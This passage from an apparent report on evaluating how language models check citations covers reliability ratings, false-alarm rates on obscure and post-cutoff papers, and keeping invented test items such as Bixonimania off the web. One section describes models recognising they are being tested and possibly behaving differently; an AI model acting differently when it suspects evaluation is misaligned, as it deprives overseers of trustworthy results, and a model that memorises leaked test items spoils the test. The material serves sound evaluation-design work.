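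Reliability ratings can be wrong too. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that one score per source ignores the subject. A website about medicines, for example, deserves more trust on drugs than on films. Guan instead gave fictional forecasters known track records, which largely determined how much trust each deserved. This doesn't test whether a model knows the reputations of real outlets, so a full test needs both real and fictional sources.

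### Famous papers and obvious tests

A test can also make checking look easier than it is by using famous papers as its real sources. The model in the earlier example recognises 90% of famous papers, 10% of obscure ones and 2% of fabrications. If it flags everything it doesn't recognise, its hit rate is 98%, and its false-alarm rate is 10% if all the real papers are famous but 90% if they are all obscure.

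The real papers should therefore include rarely cited ones and ones published after the model's training cutoff. In HALLMARK, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% on papers from 2021 to 2023 to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Two Claude models with later cutoffs showed almost no rise. Kim and colleagues could not fully determine whether this was because the models were better calibrated or because they had seen the newer papers in training.

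Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. A model that recognised a test full of planted citations might become more suspicious than it would be with an ordinary user. In *The SMeL Test*, models occasionally suspected that the facts were fictional.

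It isn't clear how much a model's awareness of being tested affects the results in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such remarks had little effect on what reasoning models did. Researchers can reduce the risk of distorted results by placing a few fabricated references among many real ones in ordinary requests, and by comparing the results with how the model treats references in real conversations.

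### Keeping invented items off the web

Bixonimania, a disease invented as a test item, ended up in a peer-reviewed article. Such leaks can spoil a test because a model may learn the invention as fact, or may learn that it is a famous fake and answer correctly without judging the source. A model with search would now find the answer on many pages, including Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

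The simplest safeguard is never to post the invented material online. Researchers can put it in a saved collection of pages behind a simulated search tool, and run the test through a service whose contract forbids training on user submissions. The experiments described earlier found that posting an invention with a warning, or deleting it later, may not be enough.

Another risk is that models may train on a test once it is published. HALLMARK keeps 454 of its references hidden and puts unique marker words in its entries, so that a model's reproducing a marker shows it has trained on them. The hidden set isn't completely separate from the public data, because 109 of its 244 faulty references are altered versions of papers that appear correctly there. *The SMeL Test* instead publishes a way to generate new documents, so that researchers can replace the old ones.

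Researchers should search the web for every invented title and name before each round of testing and retire any that have appeared. Some material may still leak, so it is safer to invent a board game than a disease, and to restrict fabricated references that name real scientists to the private set.
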